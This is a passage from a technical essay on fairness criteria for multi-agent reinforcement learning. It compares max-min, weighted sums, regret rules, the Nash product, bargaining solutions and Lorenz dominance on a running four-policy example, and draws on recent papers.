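C totals 22. Taking a third of a unit from each agent in C reduces the total to 21, and the same steps show that this reduced version ties with B. Every agent does better in C than in the reduced version, so C ranks above B. A planner who can't compare levels across agents can't tell that B is perfectly even.

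The regret rules' choices also stay the same when each agent's zero is shifted separately, yet these rules don't always tie B with D. Milnor's argument doesn't apply to them because they use the ideal point, which depends on every option in the menu, and so they violate independence.

A planner who can compare agents' levels but not their gains is led to leximin, as the section on max-min explained. Being able to compare both makes more rules possible. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a family of rules that score each policy by its smallest weighted sum over some fixed set of weights. This is the earlier game against an opponent, with limits on the weights the opponent may choose. The family includes both max-min and the weighted sum. Further conditions, including approval of Pigou-Dalton transfers, narrow it to the generalised Gini function.

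In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006), Roberts concludes that even when the planner can fully compare agents' levels and gains, the feasible rules must be insensitive to a range of distributional issues. For example, the planner still can't treat a gap as less serious when everyone is better off, which was the objection to fixed rank weights. To do that, the planner needs to know where zero is.

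### Changes of scale that leave each ranking intact

The table applies these ideas to the rules from earlier sections. "Shift" means adding a constant to an agent's values, and "unit" means multiplying them by a positive constant. Each rule's weights stay fixed unless the rule calculates them from the menu.

| Rule | Changes that leave the ranking intact | What the planner must compare between agents |
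|---|---|---|
| Max-min and leximin | Any increasing transformation, the same for all agents | Levels |
| Weighted sum | A separate shift per agent, one common unit | Gains |
| Minimax regret, augmented Tchebycheff and ordered weighted regret | A separate shift per agent, one common unit | Shortfalls from each agent's ideal |
| Generalised Gini function | One common shift and one common unit | Levels and gains |
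| Tchebycheff with regrets divided by each agent's range | A separate shift and unit per agent | Shares of each agent's range |
| Nash product | A separate unit per agent, with each agent's zero fixed | Proportional gains |

Max-min keeps the same ranking of policies under a wider range of transformations than the other rules, provided the same transformation is applied to every agent's expected total. For instance, squaring the totals leaves the ranking unchanged if they are all positive. Squaring each reward before adding them up would produce different totals and could change the choice.

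### Halving one agent's rewards

Suppose the first tenant had recorded the same comfort on a scale half as long, and nothing else had changed. The menu becomes A = (6, 10, 1), B = (3.5, 7, 7), C = (4, 6, 8) and D = (4, 7, 6). The table shows the choices when the controller must pick one policy outright.

| Rule | Original rewards | First agent's rewards halved |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | A | C |
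| Max-min | B | C and D tie |
| Augmented Tchebycheff, equal weights | C | B |
| Generalised Gini, weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | B | C |
| Ordered weighted regret, weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | D | D |
| Tchebycheff with regrets divided by ranges | D | D |
| Nash product | C | C |

Max-min no longer chooses B because the first agent, now at 3.5, looks worse off than anyone under C or D. Maximizing the sum no longer chooses A because moving from C to A now raises the first agent's value by 2 instead of 4.

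Ordered weighted regret happens to keep D, narrowly, with a score of 2.60 against 2.65 for B. Dividing the first agent's original rewards by four instead of two changes the choice to B. The last two rules keep their choices because changing each agent's unit separately does not affect them.

### The Nash product

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. With a baseline of zero for every agent, the products for the menu are 120 for A, 343 for B, 384 for C and 336 for D. Halving the first agent's rewards halves all four products, so C still has the largest, at 192.

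The product rule compares policies by proportional changes in the agents' values. Moving from B to C multiplies the first and third agents' values by 8/7 and the second's by 6/7. The product of these factors is about 1.12, so the rule chooses C. d'Aspremont and Gevers derive the product rule from the one for sums. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum and a change of unit into a shift, so the conditions that lead to a weighted sum of the logarithms lead to a weighted product of the original values. If the agents' names don't matter, the weights are equal.

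The Nash product's choice depends on the baseline from which gains are measured. Suppose the second agent could get 5 without any policy. Its gains are then 5 under A, 2 under B, 1 under C and 2 under D, and the products become 60, 98, 64 and 96, so the choice moves to B. A planner who uses the Nash product therefore doesn't have to compare the agents' units, but must decide what baseline each agent is entitled to. Shilov and colleagues use the outcome in which an agent gets no resources as the baseline, which suits dividing bandwidth better than setting a thermostat.

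Ogryczak places the Nash product in a family of rules that maximise the sum of v^(1−α)/(1−α) over positive values v, or the sum of log v when α = 1. Setting α = 0 gives the sum, α = 1 gives the Nash product, and the rule approaches leximin as α grows. On the menu, the choice is A when α is below about 0.16, C from there up to about 4.8, and B beyond that. The Nash product lets each agent have its own unit, but all other members of the family need a common unit, and all of those except the sum also need a fixed zero.

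### What recent axioms for fair policies assume

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument for the Nash product to MDPs. They require that a fair objective respect Pareto dominance, not depend on the agents' names, satisfy a continuity condition, and rank any two policies using only the ratio of each agent's values under them. When each state has at least four actions, the Nash product is the only objective that meets all four conditions, up to an increasing transformation.

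The theorem depends mainly on the condition on ratios, which max-min and the generalised Gini function both fail. For example, the vectors (1, 4) and (2, 2) have the same ratios, agent by agent, as (10, 4) and (20, 2), so an objective that meets the condition must rank both pairs the same way. Max-min prefers (2, 2) in the first pair but (10, 4) in the second, because multiplying the first agent's values by 10 leaves the second agent with the lower value in both vectors. Someone who thinks it matters who is worse off has a good reason to reject the condition. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for the Nash product only when the planner already believes that the agents' units can't be compared.

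Mandal and Gan also prove that the Nash policy gives each agent at least 1/n of what the max-min policy would give it, and that this bound can't be improved. A practical drawback of the product is that its bound on the loss while learning an unknown environment grows exponentially with the number of agents. Part of this growth comes from units. With H steps and rewards of at most 1, the minimum of the agents' total rewards can't exceed H, while their product can reach H^n. Dividing each bound by the largest possible score removes the exponential growth.

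Other recent work starts from conditions that don't mention units. Siddique and colleagues justify the generalised Gini function by the three requirements given in the section on rank weights. One of these, respect for Pigou-Dalton transfers, assumes that a unit means the same to the agent who gives it up and the agent who gains it. Tu and colleagues require a fairness measure to be monotone, concave and unaffected by agents' names, and to equal c when every agent gets c. Max-min, the generalised Gini function and the geometric mean (the Nash product with its nth root taken) all meet these conditions for positive values, so a planner can't use the conditions to decide whether units are comparable.

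*Policy Aggregation* tries to avoid the question by using only each agent's ranking of policies. Since there are infinitely many randomised policies, the method scores a policy for each agent by the share of the polytope of state-action frequencies that the agent ranks below it. The method can then apply rules from voting theory. Adding the shares across agents gives a version of the Borda count, the voting rule that gives an option one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. In the paper's experiments, quantile fairness, a rule that aims to place the policy high in every agent's ranking, looked especially appealing.

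Rankings don't depend on units, but they also hide who is badly off. An ordinary Borda count on the menu, with ties sharing points, gives A 6 points, C 4.5, D 4 and B 3.5. It selects A because two agents rank A first, even though A leaves the third agent with 1. d'Aspremont and Gevers make the same objection with three people sharing a cake. If one person always gets the smallest slice and the other two split the rest evenly, the Borda count favours making the smallest slice smaller. They think the method may be a decent political procedure but reject it as a judgement about fairness.

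### An option that nobody chooses

Dividing each agent's regret by that agent's range over the menu also removes units. This is the scaling by the ideal-nadir gap from the section on regret, and it selects D whatever units the agents use. But the ranges depend on the menu. Suppose the controller gains a fifth option, E = (0, 20, 0), which serves the second agent very well and gives the others nothing. The table shows each policy's largest scaled regret before and after E is added.

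| Policy | Without E | With E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| E | – | 1.00 |

Adding E moves the choice from D to A, although E itself is not chosen. E raises the second agent's ideal from 10 to 20, so that agent has the largest scaled regret under B, C and D. Among the original policies, A gives the second agent the most. Switching from D to A raises the second agent's value from 7 to 10 and lowers the third agent's from 6 to 1.

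Regret rules without scaling have the same problem. Adding E switches the choice to A under both the augmented Tchebycheff function with equal weights and ordered weighted regret with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). It doesn't change the choice under the rules that score each value vector by itself. Max-min still selects B, the sum still selects A, and the Nash product still selects C because E has a product of 0.

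Relative utilitarianism rescales each agent's values so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, and adds them up. Arrow objected that adding an option can change which of the existing options this rule selects. With the original options, A beats C by 2.0 to 1.2. Adding (0, 0, 0), which every agent considers the worst option, changes the ranges, and C then beats A by 2.27 to 2.13. d'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the criticism is weaker if the set of options always includes the worst imaginable outcome for each person. A planner can follow that advice by fixing the endpoints of each agent's scale in advance, but then has to justify those endpoints.

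### Three bargaining solutions and what each gives up

Bargaining theory shows that a planner can't avoid this kind of choice by finding a better formula. The theory starts from a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Here we assume it is zero for everyone. The argument concerns three properties that a solution might have.

- **Unit-free:** changing one agent's unit doesn't change which outcome is chosen.
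- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that were not chosen doesn't change the choice.
- **Monotonicity:** adding options never makes an agent worse off, as long as nobody's ideal value changes.

The next table lists three well-known solutions and their properties in the standard case, where two agents can use lotteries and can always accept less than they are offered.

| Solution | What it aims for | Unit-free | Independent | Monotone | Choice on the menu |
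|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | Yes | Yes | No | C |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each agent's ideal gain | Yes | No | Yes | D |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | No | Yes | Yes | B |

A finite menu usually has no option that gives all agents equal fractions of their ideals or equal gains, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution maximises the smallest fraction and the egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain. The egalitarian solution is then max-min. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects D, where the agents get 67, 70 and 75 per cent of their ideals. It is also the Tchebycheff rule with the disagreement point in place of the nadir, because an agent's scaled regret is then the fraction by which it falls short of its ideal.

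In the following example, the Nash solution breaks monotonicity. Two agents can choose (10, 0), (0, 10), (8, 8) or any lottery among them, and the Nash solution is (8, 8). When the option (10, 7.6) is added, the second agent can do at least as well as before for any value the first agent gets. But the Nash solution moves to (10, 7.6), so the added option lowers the second agent's value from 8 to 7.6. The other two solutions instead select a lottery worth about 8.06 to each agent.

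Nash proved that his solution is the only one that is Pareto-optimal, treats symmetric agents alike, does not depend on units and satisfies independence. His solution is not monotonic, so a planner who wants the first three properties and monotonicity must give up independence.

*Rational Bargaining* reaches a similar trade-off from a different requirement, that the chosen policy be consistent with expected utility for the group. The paper keeps the condition that units don't matter and requires only a weak form of independence, which both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions satisfy. Together with its conditions on lotteries, this leads to relative utilitarianism, with the disagreement point scoring 0. When the numbers have an absolute meaning, such as willingness to pay, the paper drops the condition on units and imposes full independence, which gives the plain sum.

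### Should unchosen options matter?

One argument against letting extra options affect the choice is that an agent can gain by proposing an extravagant option that no one would accept, as the second agent did with E. In an MDP every policy is an option, so adding one action to one state may raise an agent's ideal and change the choice, even if the controller never uses that action. It would also seem odd for someone who prefers D to A among four policies to reverse that preference on hearing of a fifth that they would reject.

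On the other hand, what an agent gives up depends on what it could have had. If E is really available, the second agent's 7 under D is a third of what it could have received, so it may reasonably feel that it has given up more than before. Independence requires the planner to ignore this. This requirement is hard to justify when the numbers have no common unit, because the available options are then one of the few sources of information about what the numbers mean.

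That defence shows only that some opportunities should count. The second agent could get 20 only if the other two got nothing, and it is doubtful that losing such an opportunity gives it a claim against them. A planner could calculate each agent's ideal using only the policies that give everyone an agreed minimum. With a minimum of 1, E is excluded and D is chosen again. Setting the minimum still requires comparing the agents, but they can discuss it before anyone knows which policy it favours.

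Dividing by ranges also compares utilities across agents, though less visibly. On the original menu, a loss of 5 for the first agent counts as much as a loss of 4 for the second or 7 for the third. Adding E changes these amounts to 12, 14 and 8. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), the most widely studied ways of combining expected-utility preferences also make implicit comparisons. Each amounts to adding up utilities in a common unit, and they differ only in the unit implicitly used. Two planners who disagree about D and A may therefore be disagreeing about how to equate the agents' losses, so it helps to state the rates used.

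Combining rates proposed by different people is also difficult. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studies how to merge several observers' comparisons into one. If the observers can compare ratios of utility, the merged comparison must be a weighted product. If they can compare only levels and differences, the only method that meets his mild conditions is to adopt one observer's comparisons and ignore the rest.

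## Can unbalanced policies be ruled out without choosing a rule?

Every rule so far has required the planner to justify a set of weights, a reference point or a baseline. Perny and colleagues, whose objection to such rules appeared in the first section, argue that a planner who knows only that balance is desirable should discard the policies that fail a mild test of balance and keep all the others. Their test is Lorenz dominance, which comes from the curves economists use to compare income distributions.

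### Running totals from the worst-off agent

The Lorenz vector of a value vector v is its list of running totals, starting from the smallest value:

L(v) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎ + … + v₍ₙ₎).

The first entry of a Lorenz vector is the worst-off agent's value and the last is the total. One value vector Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector is at least as large in every entry and larger in at least one. A vector is Lorenz-optimal if no feasible vector Lorenz-dominates it.

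For example, neither of (11, 11) and (12, 9) Pareto-dominates the other, but their Lorenz vectors are (11, 22) and (9, 21), so (11, 11) Lorenz-dominates (12, 9). The same conclusion follows from a Pigou-Dalton transfer and a Pareto improvement. Moving one unit from the first agent to the second turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), and giving the second agent one more unit then produces (11, 11).

Perny and colleagues recall K. M. Chong's 1976 theorem that if one vector Lorenz-dominates another, some sequence of transfers and Pareto improvements leads from the worse to the better. Conversely, no such step leads to a vector that ranks lower. Lorenz dominance is therefore the smallest transitive relation that respects both Pareto dominance and Pigou-Dalton transfers. Anyone who accepts those two principles, and whose preferences are transitive, must accept every ranking it gives.

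Ogryczak defines the same relation, Lorenz dominance, as agreement among all preferences that favour higher values, do not depend on which agent gets which value, and favour transfers from better-off to worse-off agents. All of them rank (0.02, 0.99) above (0.01, 1), because transferring 0.01 from the second agent to the first turns (0.01, 1) into (0.02, 0.99). They disagree about (0.01, 1) and (0.02, 0.02), since leximin ranks (0.02, 0.02) higher and the product of values ranks (0.01, 1) higher, so Lorenz dominance leaves that pair unranked. *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) credits a similar result to Shorrocks and Kakwani, who linked higher Lorenz totals to higher scores on a wide range of welfare functions.

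For costs or regrets, the running totals start from the largest entry, and smaller totals are better. Perny and Spanjaard (2012), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Robustness in Search Problems with Multiple Scenarios*, use this version to choose routes, with traffic scenarios in place of agents. In their example, an ambulance driver has eleven routes, each with one cost per scenario. Six are Pareto-optimal, and three of those are Lorenz-optimal: (9, 9), (10, 7) and (5, 11). The route costing (10, 7) has neither the lowest average cost nor the lowest worst-case cost, but it is close on both, and Perny and Spanjaard think a robust method should not rule it out.

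### The same policies, reached through weights

The generalised Gini functions offer another way to describe the Lorenz-optimal policies. As with the sums of regrets in the linear program for an OWA, an OWA of values equals

(w₁ − w₂)L₁ + (w₂ − w₃)L₂ + … + wₙLₙ,

where Lₖ is the k-th entry of the Lorenz vector. If the rank weights are positive and strictly decreasing, every coefficient is positive, so a vector that Lorenz-dominates another also scores higher. The best policy under such weights is therefore Lorenz-optimal.

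The converse holds when the controller may use lotteries. Do and Usunier (2022) prove it in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* for recommender systems that show items in a partly random order, and the argument carries over to randomised policies. Each Lₖ is the smallest total that any group of k agents receives. For a lottery between two policies, this total is at least the average of the two policies' smallest totals, because different groups may do worst under each policy. The attainable Lorenz vectors, together with everything below them, therefore form a convex set. Every Lorenz-optimal vector lies on the upper boundary of this set, where a flat surface can touch the set without cutting through it. The slopes of that surface are non-negative and give the differences between successive rank weights. Some slopes may be zero, so the weights never increase from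 the worst-off to the best-off but need not strictly decrease.

Without lotteries the set can have dents, and weighted sums can miss the efficient solutions there, as the first section showed and *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes in general. An OWA can miss them too, because it is a weighted sum of Lorenz totals. The ambulance routes come close to such a case. Their Lorenz vectors (9, 18), (10, 17) and (11, 16) lie on one line, so the route costing (10, 7) is optimal only when the rank weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and then it ties with the other two. If it cost (10.4, 7), it would still be Lorenz-optimal among the fixed routes, but no rank weights would select it. A driver who could toss a coin between the routes costing (9, 9) and (5, 11) would have expected costs of (7, 10), which are better than (10.4, 7) by the Lorenz test.

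One reason Do and Usunier explore the options with generalised Gini functions is that varying the rank weights reaches every Lorenz-optimal policy. They point out that varying α in the previous section's family of rules, which includes the Nash product, doesn't in general do so.

### How many policies survive

Lorenz dominance leaves only the two most even splits on the chain of decisions, which are (3, 4) and (4, 3) when N = 3.

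Perny and colleagues then change the chain so that the test removes nothing. The second agent starts with a large lead, and each later choice gives either some amount to the first agent or twice that amount to the second. With N = 3, the possible vectors are (0, 24), (1, 22), (2, 20) and (3, 18), and their Lorenz vectors are (0, 24), (1, 23), (2, 22) and (3, 21). Each step towards balance raises the smallest value by 1 and lowers the total by 1, so no Lorenz vector dominates another. In general, 2^(N−1) vectors remain.

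One policy can Lorenz-dominate another only if its total is at least as large. A more equal policy with even a slightly smaller total therefore cannot rule out a less equal one, however badly off the less equal policy leaves the poorer agent. For example, the test keeps both (100, 0) and (49, 49). If a single policy has the largest total, it always survives.

Finding the remaining policies can also be hard. Perny and Spanjaard prove that deciding whether any route Lorenz-dominates a given cost vector is NP-complete. Suppose each step of a journey adds a given amount to one of two costs, and the driver chooses which. Deciding whether some route does as well as a perfectly even split is then the same as deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known hard problem. Discarding unbalanced part-routes along the way can also eliminate a better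 route. A part-route costing (3, 2) Lorenz-dominates one costing (1, 4), but if both continue with a stretch costing (3, 1), the totals are (6, 3) and (4, 5), and the second route Lorenz-dominates the first. This is the same failure of the Bellman principle that made value iteration fail in the two-state example.

Perny and colleagues therefore approximate the set of Lorenz-optimal vectors with a short list. For every Lorenz-optimal vector, the list must contain one whose Lorenz totals, multiplied by 1 + ε, are at least as large, where ε is the tolerance. To build the list, they divide the space of Lorenz vectors into cells whose sides grow by a factor of 1 + ε. For a given cell, a linear program maximises the total value while keeping the other Lorenz totals at least as high as those at the cell's lower corner. If the program finds a policy that reaches the cell, the method stores that policy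 and skips the other cells it covers. The program represents the Lorenz totals with the same thresholds and excess variables used for an OWA.

An alternative is to approximate the whole Pareto front and then discard the policies that fail the Lorenz test. Perny and colleagues timed both methods on random problems with 50 states, five actions and three agents, averaging over ten runs.

| Tolerance | Pareto front first | Lorenz totals directly |
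|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 265.7 s | 5.4 s |
| 0.10 | 169.4 s | 4.8 s |
| 0.15 | 126.7 s | 4.4 s |
| 0.20 | 101.7 s | 4.2 s |

The direct method is faster partly because Lorenz totals can only increase along the list, which rules out many cells. With three agents, values up to 10,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, that leaves 186,935 cells instead of 941,192. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

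For two agents, a greedy method also finds the shortest possible list. On the second chain with N = 30, where more than 500 million vectors are Lorenz-optimal, four policies suffice at a tolerance of 0.05 and one at 0.20. That single policy must give the poorer agent at least five sixths of the most it could get, and its total may be as much as a sixth below the largest possible. At this tolerance, using the short list fixes how much total value to sacrifice for balance, which the cautious planner wanted to leave open.

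### How cautious is the test on the menu?

The table shows the four policies' running totals for values, where higher is better, and then for regrets, where lower is better.

| Policy | Totals of values | Totals of regrets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 11, 23 | 7, 7, 7 |
| B | 7, 14, 21 | 5, 8, 9 |
| C | 6, 14, 22 | 4, 8, 8 |
| D | 6, 13, 21 | 4, 7, 9 |

Applied to values, the test removes only D = (8, 7, 6). B dominates D because moving one unit from the first agent to the third turns D into B. C also dominates D, because swapping the second and third agents' values in D gives (8, 6, 7), and adding one unit for the third agent then gives C. The remaining policies, A, B and C, are the choices of the largest total, max-min and the Nash product, respectively.

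On regrets, the test removes B, because both C and D dominate it, and keeps A, C and D. The version for values discards D, although D minimises ordered weighted regret with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The version for regrets discards B, although max-min selects it and its outcome is perfectly even. A planner therefore can't use either version without deciding whether agents should share results or sacrifices. Keeping only the policies that pass both versions would leave A and C and remove B and D, the two policies in dispute.

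A, the most lopsided policy, survives both versions, even when lotteries are allowed, because it has the largest total value and the smallest total regret. When regrets are compared, lotteries remove C and D, since the lottery that leaves every agent 2.55 short of its ideal dominates both. The remaining options are the lotteries between A and C that give A a probability of at least 4/11, including A itself.

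The test also relies on the previous section's assumptions about units and options. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) notes that the link between Lorenz dominance and welfare functions holds only when all utilities are comparable. If the first tenant's comfort had been recorded on a scale half as long, the running totals would be 1, 7 and 17 for A and 4, 10 and 18 for C. C would then dominate A, and the test would remove A, the most lopsided policy, only because the unit changed.

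Adding the option E = (0, 20, 0) has a stranger effect on the version for regrets. E raises the second agent's ideal to 20, and the running totals of A's regrets become 10, 17 and 17. The running totals for B, C, D and E are at least as high at every position, so A dominates them all. The cautious planner is left with only A, which gives the third agent 1.

The last assumption is that all agents have equal claims. Suppose instead that the first two agents each stand for two people and the third for one. Counting every person, D gives (8, 8, 7, 7, 6) and C gives (8, 8, 6, 6, 8). The running totals, starting from the lowest value, are 6, 13, 20, 28, 36 for D and 6, 12, 20, 28, 36 for C, so D now dominates C, whereas C dominated D before. The test's verdicts hold for all rank weights that don't increase with rank, so the planner doesn't have to choose among those weights. But the planner must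 first decide what to share, in which units and among whom.

### A dial between Pareto and Lorenz

Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, let the planner choose how strict the test is. They sort a value vector from smallest to largest, call the result σ(v), and compare

λσ(v) + (1 − λ)L(v)

entry by entry, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares the sorted values directly, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3) because 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. They prove that the set of surviving policies never shrinks as λ rises, and that it always contains the Lorenz-optimal policies and never goes beyond the Pareto front.

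In the example of (11, 11) and (12, 9), the first entries are 11 and 9 for any λ. The last entries are 22 − 11λ and 21 − 9λ, so (11, 11) dominates only if λ is at most 1/2. Above 1/2, moving from (12, 9) to (11, 11) lowers the last entry, because the better-off agent's loss of 1 counts for more than the gain of 1 in the total.

The transfer principle fails for every λ above 0. Moving one unit from the 8 to the 6 turns (6, 8) into (7, 7), which keeps the total at 14 but lowers the largest value. The last entry therefore falls, and (7, 7) no longer dominates (6, 8). Setting λ = 1 doesn't restore the full Pareto front, because sorting still assumes that the agents are interchangeable. On the menu, C dominates D at every λ, since C's sorted values are (6, 8, 8) and D's are (6, 7, 8). B dominates D only at λ = 0.

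Michailidis and colleagues tested the idea on public transport planning. A controller draws a transport line across a grid map of Xi'an or Amsterdam, one cell at a time. The cells fall into two to ten groups by average house price, and each group's reward is the share of its travel demand that the line satisfies. Their method trains one neural network to draw lines that achieve a list of rewards given as input. The network learns by imitating the runs found so far that are close to the Lorenz-optimal ones. An earlier method, the Pareto conditioned network, works the same way but imitates runs close to the Pareto front.

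In Xi'an, with ten groups, the earlier method ended with more than 60 policies, while the Lorenz version had fewer than ten however many groups there were. With few groups, the earlier method covered a wider range of outcomes, as expected, since it keeps extreme policies. Its hypervolume collapsed once there were more than seven groups, while the Lorenz version kept learning. A smaller set of policies is easier to learn and to read. All methods had only 30,000 training steps, which particularly hurt a third method whose original tests on large problems used more than 200,000.

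The Lorenz version also scored higher on Sen welfare, the total multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, for every number of groups. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sen welfare is a generalised Gini function. To measure how good a set of policies was, Michailidis and colleagues had to adopt one of the rules that the set was meant to leave open. They also say that their method is designed to do well on Sen welfare.

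Relaxing the test can let through a much less balanced policy, as a comparison in Xi'an shows. A line found with λ = 0 gave three groups rewards of 52, 61 and 47 (in ten-thousandths), and a line found with λ = 1 gave them 33, 63 and 50. The second line gives its worst-off group much less, 33 against 47, and has a lower total, 146 against 160. It survives at λ = 1 only because its best-served group gets 63 instead of 61.

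Michailidis and colleagues also run into the test's inability to rank outcomes when a transfer to the worse-off agent lowers the total. They point out that (8, 0) survives beside (3, 4) because neither of the Lorenz vectors, (0, 8) and (3, 7), dominates the other, and they consider (8, 0) an undesirable target for training. One of their remedies divides the largest total from any run equally among the agents and discards stored runs that are far from the resulting point. For these two vectors, the point is (4, 4), and the filter discards (8, 0) first. This works, but it is compromise programming with a perfectly even reference point, so the training procedure again relies on a specific rule.

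### Who picks from the list

The network that Siddique and colleagues train for many sets of rank weights also yields a list of policies. To justify the approach, they prove that for any rank weights, some optimal policy is in the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that are best for some weighted sum of values. The proof relies on lotteries, because without them steep rank weights may select a policy that is best for no weighted sum, like (4, 4) in the first section. Their best version ended with about 15 policies on the species problem, 36 on resource gathering and 51 on the advertising problem. The Pareto conditioned network had about 44 on the advertising problem, so requiring fairness for each set of weights didn't shorten the list there.

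Both methods postpone the judgement until after training, when Michailidis and colleagues expect a decision-maker to define fairness and choose a policy accordingly. This helps because comparing two transport lines on a map is easier than justifying a number such as 0.6. A person who sees that the last unit gained by the worst-served group takes ten units from the others may form a view that an abstract question about weights would not have drawn out.

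Postponing the choice helps less when the agents are different people, because someone must still choose for them. On the menu, the first two agents prefer A to B and C, so a majority vote on the remaining policies selects A and leaves the third agent with 1. If an official chooses instead, the official's idea of fairness decides the outcome. Calling the set of policies "fair" may make that choice look more neutral than it is, because every policy in the set, including the one that maximises the total, can be said to have passed a test of fairness.

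A controller that must act without supervision needs a complete ranking, and agreement on transfers and Pareto improvements doesn't provide one. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (2026) starts from a ranking of Lorenz curves, adds structural axioms from decision theory, and deduces that the ranking must follow a generalised Gini function. It describes this conclusion as considerably stronger than its moral premise. The extra strength comes from axioms about consistency, not fairness, which fix the form of the rule. The weights must still come from the planner's own ranking of outcomes, so a planner who began with Lorenz dominance to avoid choosing rank weights would still have to choose them.
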